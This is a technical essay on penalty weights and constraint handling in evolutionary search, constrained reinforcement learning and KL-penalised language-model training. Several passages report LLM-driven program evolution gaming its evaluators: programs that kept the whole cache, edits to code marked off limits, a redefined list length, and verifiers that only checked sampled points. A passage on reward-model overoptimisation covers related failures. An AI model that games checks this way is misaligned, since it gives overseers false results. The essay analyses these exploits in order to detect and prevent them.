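With R = 1, Powell and Skolnick's method found no feasible solution in 11 of its runs on Deb's crescent-shaped problem, a clear case of a badly weighted penalty. In the one run that Deb follows in detail, none of the 50 starting candidates was feasible. Within ten generations the population had gathered at (2.891, 2.118), close to the unconstrained optimum at (3, 2), and it stayed there.

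The point has an objective of 0.417 and breaks one constraint by about 3.38, so at R = 1 it scores about 3.8, which is better than the best feasible point's 13.59. The Lagrange multiplier at the best feasible point is about 6.9, so a small violation there lowers the objective by about 6.9 per unit, while a weight of 1 adds a penalty of only 1 per unit.

The method's preference for feasible candidates couldn't help, because the low penalty had drawn the population away from the crescent-shaped feasible region before any feasible candidate appeared. Deb then repeated the run from the same 50 candidates, changing only the rules to his own, and it ended at a feasible point with an objective of 13.66.

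Deb notes that a large enough R weakens the false optimum, but that how large it must be depends on the problem. On his problem with 38 inequality constraints, Powell and Skolnick's method with R = 1 averaged less than 20 per cent of the best known objective value.

### Penalties that can disappear

Coello Coello warned that Smith and Tate's adaptive penalty drops to zero when the best objective value among feasible candidates equals the best among all candidates. The formula is based on the assumption that the best candidate overall is then feasible, but an infeasible candidate may have the same objective value.

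Suppose the lightest safe beam weighs 100 kilograms, and another beam of the same weight exceeds its stress limit by 50 per cent. If no beam is lighter, the penalty is zero, so the two beams tie, and an unsafe beam of 110 kilograms ranks above a safe one of 130 kilograms.

The damage may not last long, because the gap becomes 1 once a mutation produces an unsafe beam of 99 kilograms. With a near-feasibility threshold of 0.2, the beam that exceeds its limit by 50 per cent then scores 106.25 and falls behind. Coello Coello found this flaw by reading the formula and doesn't report a run that it ruined.

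He also sees a danger when the gap between the two values is very wide, because every infeasible candidate then receives a severe penalty. Coit and Smith answered that this seldom happens in practice, since their selection keeps out candidates far from the feasible region. They still proposed changing the two values in the first generations.

Coello Coello's own method evolves the penalty weights in a second population and ignores infeasible candidates when scoring them. If it counted those candidates, it would be open to a more direct exploit. When minimizing mass, penalty weights of zero could produce a population of 40-kilogram beams that all collapse, with an average score of 40, while sensible weights might average 105. Selection would then favor the zero weights, which remove the penalty.

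The method also adds the number of feasible candidates to their average score. This brings back the problem of units, because the average is in units of the objective and the count is not. With 60 candidates, the count can add up to 60, which would far outweigh welded-beam costs of 2 or 3 but matter much less on Himmelblau's problem, where results differed by hundreds between runs. Coello Coello accepts that the average may need a scaling factor, which would effectively be a penalty weight.

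### Results better than the optimum

Himmelblau's problem, known as g04 in the benchmark set, has a best feasible value of about −30,665.5. Runarsson and Yao report that Homaifar, Lai and Qi had found a similar solution with a genetic algorithm, but that it violated two constraints. (Deb credits the same paper with only −30,005.7, so he may have meant a different solution.) The cause may have been the size of the penalty rather than the constraint check, since Homaifar and colleagues used a squared penalty, which is very small for small violations.

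The constraint check is a much more likely cause in Coello Coello's comparison of seven methods. One constraint in this problem includes the term 0.0006262 x₁x₄ in Deb's paper, but 0.00026 x₁x₄ in Coello Coello's survey. At the known optimum, the constraint function should equal 92, its upper limit. With the smaller coefficient it equals 90.71, so the search can move past that optimum to better values. The best value that satisfies the altered constraint is about −31,025.6, and Coello Coello's best result was −31,020.859.

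All seven methods beat −30,665.5 in their best runs. Even the death penalty reached −30,790.271, so the wrong coefficient was almost certainly in the program as well as in the printed text, and no penalty weight could have corrected it.

The seven methods can still be compared with each other, because they all solved the same altered problem. But the survey also concludes that every genetic algorithm beat the mathematical programming method, which had reached −30,373.949. That conclusion doesn't follow if the older result used the correct coefficient, as seems likely.

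A tolerance deliberately relaxes an equality constraint by a small amount, which can let a search slightly beat the true optimum. Runarsson and Yao's best result on g05, for example, was 5,126.497, against a true optimum of 5,126.498. For small tolerances, the possible gain is roughly the tolerance times the Lagrange multiplier, summed over the constraints. Larger gains need another explanation, as does the gain of 355 on Himmelblau's problem, which had no equality constraints to relax.

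A similar calculation is useful for recent record packings. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs by having a language model write the mutations. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a similar system. Researchers tested both systems on packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii.

According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586276 under a checker that allowed no overlap. ShinkaEvolve then reached 2.635983283 under one that allowed an overlap of 0.0000001. Shrinking all 26 radii by that tolerance would remove every overlap and lower the score by at most 0.0000026. ShinkaEvolve's lead of about 0.00012 is too large to come from the tolerance.

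*Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026), which uses conventional solvers, warns that these can improve the objective by violating constraints within their feasibility tolerance. Some of the paper's own improvements were about as small as the usual tolerance of one part in a million, so they could have come from such violations. To prevent this, the constraints were tightened so that a solution slightly outside the new limits still met the original ones, and every final packing was then checked with zero tolerance.

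### When a trivial solution scores best

Genetic programming evolves whole programs, and its users often penalise length. Soule, Foster and Dickinson (*Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, 1996) found that without a limit, programs grew indefinitely whether or not their solutions improved, and that most of the added code did nothing. When the researchers removed code that had no function, programs still grew, this time by adding code that could have had an effect but never ran. Only a penalty on length kept program size bounded.

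Genetic programming runs often gave worse results when they penalized program size. *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure* (1998) traces the poor averages to "failed" populations, which obscured the ones where the penalty had worked.

A fixed penalty on length could produce such a split. Suppose a program's score is its error plus R for each instruction. A one-instruction program has an error of 10, and a good 40-instruction program has an error of 2. The longer program wins if R is below about 0.2. But early in the run, the best 40-instruction program may still have an error of 9, so it wins only if R is below about 0.026. At R = 0.1, a slowly improving population may shrink to one-instruction programs before it finds a longer program whose lower error outweighs the penalty, while a population that improves quickly avoids this.

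A badly designed penalty can also reward inaction. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per metre and loses 5 per collision. Early in the search, a robot that hits something every four metres scores −1 over that distance, so one that stands still and scores 0 does better. Driving ten metres without a collision would earn 10 points, but the population has to get through a phase of bad driving first. A penalty of 5 may therefore be too high for the search even if it is reasonable for the finished robot.

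Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, in which they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. The search sometimes drifted toward stable but trivial solutions, and they considered a well-designed verifier, the program that scores candidates, essential for avoiding these.

### Cache policies that kept everything

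When a language model processes a long prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache. An eviction policy saves memory by selecting which tokens to drop. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. The objective was to maximize the model's score on a test of long prompts, and the constraint was a budget for the number of tokens kept.

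Two of the four runs in one experiment reported a score of 95.6, the same as without compression, and both winning programs kept every token. The program was supposed to move the best tokens to the end of a list and return only as many of them as the budget allowed. A mutation had deleted the few characters that cut the list, so the program returned all of it, and the evaluator never checked its length.

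Poudel and colleagues added the check, repaired both programs and tested them again with 88 per cent of the cache removed. The scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. The team's best policy scored 84.6 on the same test, and an existing method, ChunkKV, scored 69.2.

Because the budget was misstated, the evaluator recorded no violation, and any penalty weight would have been multiplied by zero. If the evaluator had counted the surplus tokens, a moderate weight would have been enough. The program that kept the whole cache instead of 12 per cent of it scored about 27.5 points more than the better of the two repaired programs. A weight of more than about 31 points per full cache of surplus tokens would therefore have ranked the repaired program first.

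The same edit appeared in a longer run. By iteration 1,073, that run had found a genuine policy that scored 90.7, within about half a point of the team's best. By iteration 1,264, a program that kept every token ranked first with 95.6, and the search did not retain the genuine policy. This time the edit was in a part of the program that comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve didn't enforce the marking, and its default prompt didn't mention it to the language model.

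Poudel and colleagues blame the missing check rather than the search. Their evaluator now treats a list of the wrong length as invalid output instead of giving it a low score, which amounts to a death penalty for that constraint.

Even a length check can fail if it relies on the candidate's own code. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, one user describes a program that created its own kind of list and redefined what its length meant. A check that used that definition could get the wrong length. It would be safer to copy the output into an ordinary list and count the items there. The study also reports that using an AI reviewer to look for known loopholes before each run was effective, but that exploits still commonly emerged during the runs.

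Georgiev and colleagues describe a different kind of loophole. Some of their problems required constraints to hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but the verifier tested them only at separate points. For example, if it tests a function at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, then −sin²(100πx) is zero at every tested point but falls to −1 between them. The measured violation is zero, so a heavier penalty has no effect, but testing between the points reveals the violation.

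*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and spread its trick through the population. The paper's system, Vesper, has a separate AI agent read the code of every candidate that passes evaluation. Candidates that the agent judges to be cheating can't become parents. This may catch tricks that nobody thought to write a test for, but the constraint then depends partly on the agent's judgement.

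### Wrong weight, wrong formulation or poor search?

Researchers have explained the failures of these penalties in different ways. Coello Coello mostly blamed the settings. He suggested that the dynamic penalty did worse than the death penalty on the welded beam because its penalty factor was inappropriate, and he attributed the annealing method's result to its cooling schedule. Deb attributed the false optimum to the penalty formula, because it scores infeasible candidates by adding the objective to the violation. Runarsson and Yao stressed that the search algorithm also matters, citing the improvement on g10 when the step sizes adapted more slowly.

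A user can often tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If raising R shrinks the violation, the penalty was too small. If the program reports no violation at any R but an independent check finds one, the constraint is misstated. If every run ends at a different feasible design and all are poor, the search is probably converging too early, perhaps because R is too high. Testing a lower R and added diversity separately would help identify the cause.

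Some warning signs can be seen before running any of these tests. A result close to the unconstrained optimum is suspicious when the constraint should make the objective noticeably worse. Deb's false optimum was next to the unconstrained optimum at (3, 2), and the faulty cache policies scored the same as no compression. A sudden jump in score, like the one from 90.7 to 95.6 in the longer cache run, is another sign.

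Averages can hide the problem when only some runs fail, so it helps to look at each run separately. For genetic programming, *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure* proposes measuring how program size relates to performance within a population, as a partial indicator of whether that population will succeed.

Smaller exploits are harder to notice. A cache policy that stored twice as much as its budget allowed would probably have scored below the uncompressed model, and it could easily have been mistaken for an ordinary improvement.

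## Do the same problems arise in constrained reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, usually a neural network. Training changes the policy so that it earns more reward per episode, or attempt at the task. Most current methods keep a single policy, estimate how a small change to each of its parameters would affect the reward, and adjust all the parameters slightly to increase it.

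A safety requirement that isn't part of the reward has no effect on training, just as a load requirement has no effect on the design of a beam scored only by its weight. The simplest remedy is again a penalty, which can fail in familiar ways. Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe.

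### A budget for cost

They recommend stating the requirement as a constraint instead. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 whenever a robot touches something fragile and 0 otherwise. The task is to

maximise the expected reward per episode
subject to an expected cost per episode of at most d

where the user chooses the budget d. Higher scores are better in this section, so a penalty lowers them.

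Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent can behave in two ways. A careful policy earns 10 at a cost of 5, and a reckless one earns 30 at a cost of 50. The usual penalty subtracts the weight times the whole cost:

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.444 | Score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Reckless | 30 | 50 | 10 | 7.8 | 5 |
| Mixed, 44% reckless | 18.9 | 25 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 6.4 |

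The reckless policy wins at any weight below 0.444, which is its extra reward of 20 divided by its extra cost of 45. Above that weight the careful policy wins. But the reckless policy breaks the budget, and the careful one leaves 20 of it unused. The best allowed behaviour is to choose between them at random before each episode and be reckless 44 per cent of the time. This costs exactly 25 on average and earns 18.9. (The share equals the weight only because the extra reward and the unused budget both happen to be 20.)

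No weight makes this mixture the single best policy. At 0.444 every mixture scores the same, and at any other weight one of the two original policies does better. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that the need for randomness is a general feature of constrained problems. The search for an optimal policy can ignore policies that act at random only when there are no constraints.

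A penalty on only the part of the average cost above 25 would rank the mixture first at any weight above 0.444 because, as with the exterior penalties in earlier sections, slack does not affect it. But the agent would need an accurate estimate of its average cost, since the penalty would switch on and off as the estimate crossed the budget.

### A weight that follows the cost

Lagrangian methods adjust the weight λ during training. After each batch of episodes, they replace it with

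λ + η (average cost − d), or zero if that is negative

where η is a step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation. The update has the same form as the one in the augmented Lagrangian methods for evolution strategies. It also resembles Bean and Hadj-Alouane's feedback rule, although that parallel is an inference from the formulas. Their rule reacts only to whether the best candidate is feasible, while this one reacts in proportion to the excess.

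Suppose the agent in the two-policy example always finds the best policy for the current weight. With η = 0.01 and λ starting at 0.5, the weight goes through 0.5, 0.3, 0.55, 0.35, 0.6, 0.4, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.25, then returns to 0.5. The reckless policy is best in four of these nine rounds, so the average over a full cycle is exactly the best mixture. But a user who keeps only the final policy gets either the reckless one or the careful one.

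A real policy needs many updates to change its behaviour, which makes the swings larger. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the update to integral control, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. The weight rises as long as the cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the budget. The penalty is then too heavy, so the cost keeps falling, and the weight comes down only after the agent has become needlessly careful.

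Their remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional term that responds to the current excess and a derivative term that responds when the cost is rising. The table shows what the proportional term does as the cost falls past a budget of 25, with a factor of 0.01 on both the accumulated and the current excess:

| Average cost | Weight, integral only | Weight with proportional term |
|---|---|---|
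| 45 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 35 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The penalty is heavier at first and drops sooner. Stooke and colleagues note that the squared term in an augmented Lagrangian, a method from classical optimisation, has a similar damping effect.

### Fixed and learned weights on robots

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared a learned penalty weight with four fixed ones. Their algorithm, RCPO, changes the weight more slowly than the policy. They proved that it converges to a feasible policy, though not necessarily the best one, provided that every local minimum of the constraint cost is feasible.

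They tested it on six simulated robots that had to move forward while keeping their average motor torque below 25 per cent. The table gives torque and reward for four of them:

| Weight | Swimmer | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4%, 94 | 37.8%, 2,990 | 36.7%, 1,313 | 24.6%, 3,364 |
| 0.00001 | 37.4%, 65 | 40.8%, 2,462 | 35.9%, 1,234 | 28.4%, 3,199 |
| 0.1 | 32.8%, 17 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 13.6%, 824 |
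| 100 | 2.4%, 12 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 16.7%, 957 | 17.8%, 266 |
| Learned | 24.0%, 73 | 26.7%, 1,547 | 15.2%, 1,032 | 25.2%, 592 |

A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 worked well for Ant, but it left Swimmer's torque over the limit and reduced HalfCheetah's reward to nothing. Tessler and colleagues conclude that a weight suited to one task can fail badly on another, as the evolutionary studies also found. With the learned weight, torque ended below the limit on three of the six robots and slightly above it on the other three. On Walker2d, training without any penalty met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as training with the learned weight.

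The comparison probably overstates the advantage of learning the weight. No fixed weight between 0.00001 and 0.1 was tested, and one in that range might have given a result near 25 per cent on HalfCheetah. RCPO also has its own settings. Tessler and colleagues started the weight at 0 for the robots but at 0.6 for a small grid world, where they also used a step size 50 times larger. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the software toolkit OmniSafe, warns that if the starting weight or the step size is too large, the agent may earn little reward, and otherwise it may break the constraint.

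OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of tests. It has 18 constrained tasks, in which a simulated robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. Ray and colleagues allowed 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 and tested several algorithms, including the popular training methods PPO and TRPO with and without a learned weight. These are averages over all 18 tasks, as percentages of the figures for PPO without a constraint:

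| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above budget | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% | 24.5% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33.1% | 1.8% | 26.5% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 78.4% | 59.3% | 64.6% |

The Lagrangian methods eliminated almost all of the constraint violation but also most of the reward. On the four-legged robot, the hardest to control, PPO-Lagrangian earned practically nothing, like the robot in the previous section that avoids collisions by standing still. Constrained Policy Optimization, which calculates a new penalty coefficient at every update, kept more reward but still far exceeded the constraint limit. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors.

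One approach in constrained reinforcement learning ranks every agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it. This resembles Deb's first rule, though the resemblance is inferred. The ranking is applied to trained agents, not during training.

With the ordinary update, Stooke and colleagues saw the cost oscillate, or overshoot and settle slowly, in most Safety Gym tasks. A larger step size removed the oscillations but lowered the reward, because the weight swung between extremes. The proportional term damped the oscillations over a wide range of step sizes and kept the reward high.

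They also dealt with the problem of units. Multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct weight 10 times larger. They rescaled the cost part of each update to match the reward part, and training then went almost the same way when rewards were 10 times larger or smaller.

Later results on PID control are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning.

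### When there are several constraints

Roy and colleagues, working with the game company Ubisoft, measured how quickly tuning penalty weights by hand becomes impractical as constraints are added. Their agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 per cent of the time, staying out of lava 99 per cent of the time and keeping some energy 99 per cent of the time. They tried seven weights per constraint, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. With the marker constraint alone, every weight produced a policy that satisfied it. With two constraints, only 2 of 49 combinations produced a feasible policy that also did the task well, and with three, none of 343 did. Good combinations may lie between the tested values, but finding them would take more training runs.

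Roy and colleagues replaced the fixed weights with learned ones and stated each limit as a share of time, so the user sets numbers with a clear meaning. The learned weights caused a new problem when the agent took a long time to satisfy a constraint. In one test, the agent was required never to touch the ground during the first 7.5 million steps, which was impossible. The weight on that constraint grew without limit and training collapsed. They prevented this by scaling the weights on the reward and the constraints so that they add up to 1.

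When Roy and colleagues imposed five constraints at once, the agent satisfied all of them but failed the main task. They then added a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach the goal in 99 per cent of episodes. The agent could now pass through policies that broke the other constraints to reach one that satisfied all of them and did the task. They describe the sixth constraint as an incentive to cross infeasible regions. The mechanism is very similar to an evolutionary search crossing a gap between feasible regions, although this parallel is an inference.

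### The state of the art

Oscillation is still a problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a widely recognised difficulty even with a single weight, and finds that using a network to set a separate weight for each situation makes it worse. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) stresses that results depend crucially on the weight, and notes that updating it automatically is standard practice despite limited evidence about how well this works.

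Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use a controller that estimates whatever is disturbing the cost, such as changes in the policy, and compensates for it. They also tighten the budget gradually, starting from the agent's current cost. This resembles Takahama and Sakai's shrinking tolerance, although the comparison is again inferred. The table shows the percentage of training during which the cost was over the limit on a simulated racing-car task, for four training algorithms:

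| Weight update | PPO | TRPO | DDPG | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81 | 64 | 71 | 75 |
| PID | 72 | 49 | 72 | 73 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 47 | 34 | 68 | 71 |

The new method helped PPO and TRPO considerably but made little difference to the other two algorithms, and even its best result was over the limit for a third of training. On another task it was over the limit for 29 to 47 per cent of training, compared with 55 to 81 per cent for the ordinary update. Part of the improvement came from the gradual budget. In a separate test without it, PPO's time over the limit on the racing-car task rose from 33 to 65 per cent of training.

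The performance of Zhang and colleagues' method still depends on its settings, although they present it as a way to avoid trial-and-error tuning. Changing one setting from 0.01 to 1 raised the share of training spent over the limit from 20 to 70 per cent, which was still better than the 79 per cent for PID control in the same test.

### Stochastic ranking for policies

*Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct transfer of evolutionary constraint handling to reinforcement learning. Xin Yao, a co-author, had also co-invented stochastic ranking. The paper builds on evolutionary reinforcement learning, in which a population of policies gathers experience for a single learner that trains by gradients. From time to time, a copy of the learner replaces the worst policy in the population.

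Adding a penalty to the learner alone didn't work well. Evolution still selected the population by reward only, so most of the learner's experience came from policies that ignored the constraint. With large weights, violations on some tasks fell early in training and then rose again. Hu and colleagues tried eight fixed weights, from 0.00001 to 100, and found none that suited all five of their robot tasks.

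Their algorithm uses stochastic ranking to order the population, based on the reward and the squared excess of cost over the limit. The learner and each member of the population also have their own learned weights, and a store of recent costs makes some of the updates steadier. On the Hopper and Swimmer tasks, it was the only method tested that met the torque limit. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, no method met the limit, but theirs violated it least. On Ant, every method met it.

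Neither stochastic ranking nor the learned weights with their store of costs did well alone, except on Ant. The learner still needed a penalty in its own reward, so ranking could not replace the weight in this hybrid. Hu and colleagues explicitly draw the parallel between the two fields and suggest reconsidering traditional evolutionary techniques for constrained reinforcement learning.

*Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses stochastic ranking, to avoid adjusting the weights in a sum of reward and penalties. It ranks policies only against others that faced the same training problem, so a policy isn't ranked lower for having faced a harder problem.

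### Where the comparison breaks down

Estimates of cost are noisy because an agent's cost varies from episode to episode, whereas calculating the stress in a beam twice normally gives the same answer. Over the 30 episodes in a Safety Gym batch for the simpler robots, the measured average cost of the 44 per cent mixture would typically be off by about 4, and it would exceed the budget of 25 nearly half the time. Deb's rules would therefore often misclassify a policy close to the limit. Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms because of this noise.

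A limit on average cost can also allow bad episodes. The mixture meets its limit even though 44 per cent of its episodes cost 50, twice that limit. In engineering design, an unsafe beam does not become acceptable when averaged with a safe one. On one Safety Gym task, *Saute RL* reported an average cost of 16.65 for TRPO-Lagrangian, but the worst 1 per cent of episodes cost at least 64. Ray and colleagues mention alternatives that limit the probability of a high cost or the average cost of the worst episodes. These constraints are also harder to satisfy. In *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021), two fixed weights both missed the required probability of safety, while a learned weight roughly met it but oscillated.

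The size of the penalty matters more under gradient training than under tournament selection. Two weights that produce the same ranking still push a gradient update in different directions, and a large weight can make the update big enough to destabilise training. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole update by 1 + λ, where λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 9, the reward counts for only a tenth of its normal strength, which may explain why heavily penalised agents often learn so little. Gradient training also updates only one policy, whereas a population could keep both the careful and the reckless policy and let the user mix them.

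A mistake in the cost function causes the same problem as a misstated constraint in evolutionary search. In some Safety Gym tasks, the scene contains a vase, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost, so a learned penalty weight would never teach the robot to avoid it. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying behaviour from the reward to the cost. They answer that agents could learn cost functions from human data, and that a rule such as not hitting people should carry over between tasks better than a reward does.

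The most serious difference is that training can do harm. An infeasible beam in an evolutionary search exists only in a computer, so crossing infeasible regions at worst wastes evaluations. A robot that learns in the real world must carry out every unsafe policy it tries. Gradually tightening budgets and searching through infeasible policies may therefore be sensible in a simulator but unacceptable outside it.

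For this reason, Ray and colleagues measure cost throughout training as well as at the end. Even an agent that stayed exactly at the cost limit throughout one of their 10-million-step runs would take 250,000 unsafe steps. They point out that standard methods of this kind must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. A slowly changing weight adds to the harm. Stooke and colleagues note that the convergence proofs rely on the weight changing more slowly than the policy, so the agent may try many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

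## Does the KL penalty in language-model training act like a penalty weight?

Developers often train a language model using rewards from a second network, the reward model. People compare several answers to the same prompt and choose the best one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people compared. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to write cheerful text, and without a penalty it produced gibberish such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They therefore charged the model for moving away from the reference model, its own state before this training. The task is to maximise

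average reward − β × KL

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models:

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/ρ(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and ρ(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it. KL is zero when the two models are identical. If the trained model always gives an answer that the reference model gives half the time, KL is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). As in the previous section, higher scores are better.

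β looks just like a penalty weight. It converts KL into units of reward, as R converts violation into units of the objective.

### One flawed answer at different weights

Suppose training could set the probability of every answer to a prompt freely. Moving a little probability from one answer to another changes the total by the difference between their values of

r(y) − β ln(π(y)/ρ(y))

where r(y) is the reward. At the optimum no such move helps, so this quantity is the same for every answer. Solving for π(y), and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives

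π(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. The best policy therefore takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescales them.

Now suppose the reference model gives a certain flawed answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above every other answer:

| β | Probability of the flawed answer | KL (nats) |
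|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.724 | 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Always giving the flawed answer would gain 10 points and add a KL divergence of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. When β equals the ratio of the two, 0.72, the flawed answer is as likely as all the others together. The minimum penalty rule uses the same kind of ratio, the gain in the objective divided by the violation. But two candidates in an evolutionary ranking swap places at that ratio, whereas here the probability changes smoothly with β, and the model still gives the flawed answer about once in 46 times at β = 1.

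A suitable β may not exist. Suppose the reference model also gives a very good answer once in 1,000 times, and this answer rightly scores 3 points above the ordinary ones. At β = 1.5 the trained model gives the good answer 0.7 per cent of the time, and at β = 0.5 it almost always gives the flawed one. The good answer's share stays below 4 per cent at every β.

Like the weights in the previous section, β depends on the units of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues normalised the reward to a mean of 0 and variance of 1 on the reference model's answers, much as users of evolutionary algorithms normalise constraints.

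### Distance from the reference is not a violation

KL is not meant to reach zero, unlike the violation in a beam design, where zero means the beam is safe. A language model with zero KL has learned nothing from the training and still makes every mistake the reference model made. The KL term also does not measure the real requirement, that the model should not give flawed answers. The penalty for an answer depends on how rare it was in the reference model, regardless of the harm it does. If the reference model had given the same flawed answer once in 100 times, the penalty for always giving it would be only 4.6β instead of 13.8β.

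A low KL doesn't prove good behaviour either. At β = 1 in the example, KL is only 0.19 nats, but about 21,500 of every million replies to this prompt are flawed, compared with one in a million before training.

Ziegler and colleagues saw a real case when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL term, so the model's output stayed close to natural language. They had told the people rating its output to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The KL term kept the text fluent but could not prevent this. They were asleep during the run and found out when it had finished.

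"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" treats fluency as part of the goal. In its story-writing tasks, people judged only the style, and the KL term was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Distance from the reference model is a fairly good measure of how much a text violates those two requirements.

### Steering towards a target

With the same β, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. In some experiments they therefore chose a target for KL and let a controller adjust β:

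error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2
new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 6 nats and the KL is 12, the error is 1. The limit reduces this to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The targets were 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 for cheerful text.

The controller that adjusts β uses the same kind of feedback as adaptive penalties in evolutionary algorithms. Unlike Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule, it responds in proportion to small errors. Its closest counterpart is ASCHEA, which steers the share of feasible candidates towards a target. The benefit is also similar, because β adjusts automatically when the reward changes scale, while the KL target in nats stays valid.

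However, unlike a share of feasible candidates, a KL target gives no information about the constraints. In the flawed-answer example, a controller with a target of 6 nats would adjust β until the model gave the flawed answer 48 per cent of the time. If KL were below 6 because the model gave that answer less often, the controller would lower β until the model gave it more often.

The controller can also set the penalty too high. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run of the training method PPO in which the reward began to fall halfway through. The model had moved far from the reference, and the KL term had grown until it dominated the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward, but with a much higher KL.

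### What the penalty bought in tests

Training a language model too hard against an imperfect reward model eventually makes its answers worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained the language model against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for its answers.

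The gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. Under reinforcement learning it followed

gold score = d (a − b ln d), with d = √KL

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a is twice b, for example, quality peaks at a KL of about 7 nats and is back at its starting level at about 55. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly learned anything.

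In most of these runs β was zero. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the reference. A larger β made the model stop earlier on the same curve, so the penalty acted much like ending training early. At a given KL, a larger β raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. In the beam example, by contrast, changing R can change which beam ranks first. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how fast the model changes, even at β = 0.

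They also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Even with n = 60,000, best-of-n has a KL of about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for a similar improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. They add that a very small but well-targeted change could alter a model's behaviour substantially while staying within a small KL limit.

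Later work extends these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a law that combines the KL budget with the amount of comparison data. The law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

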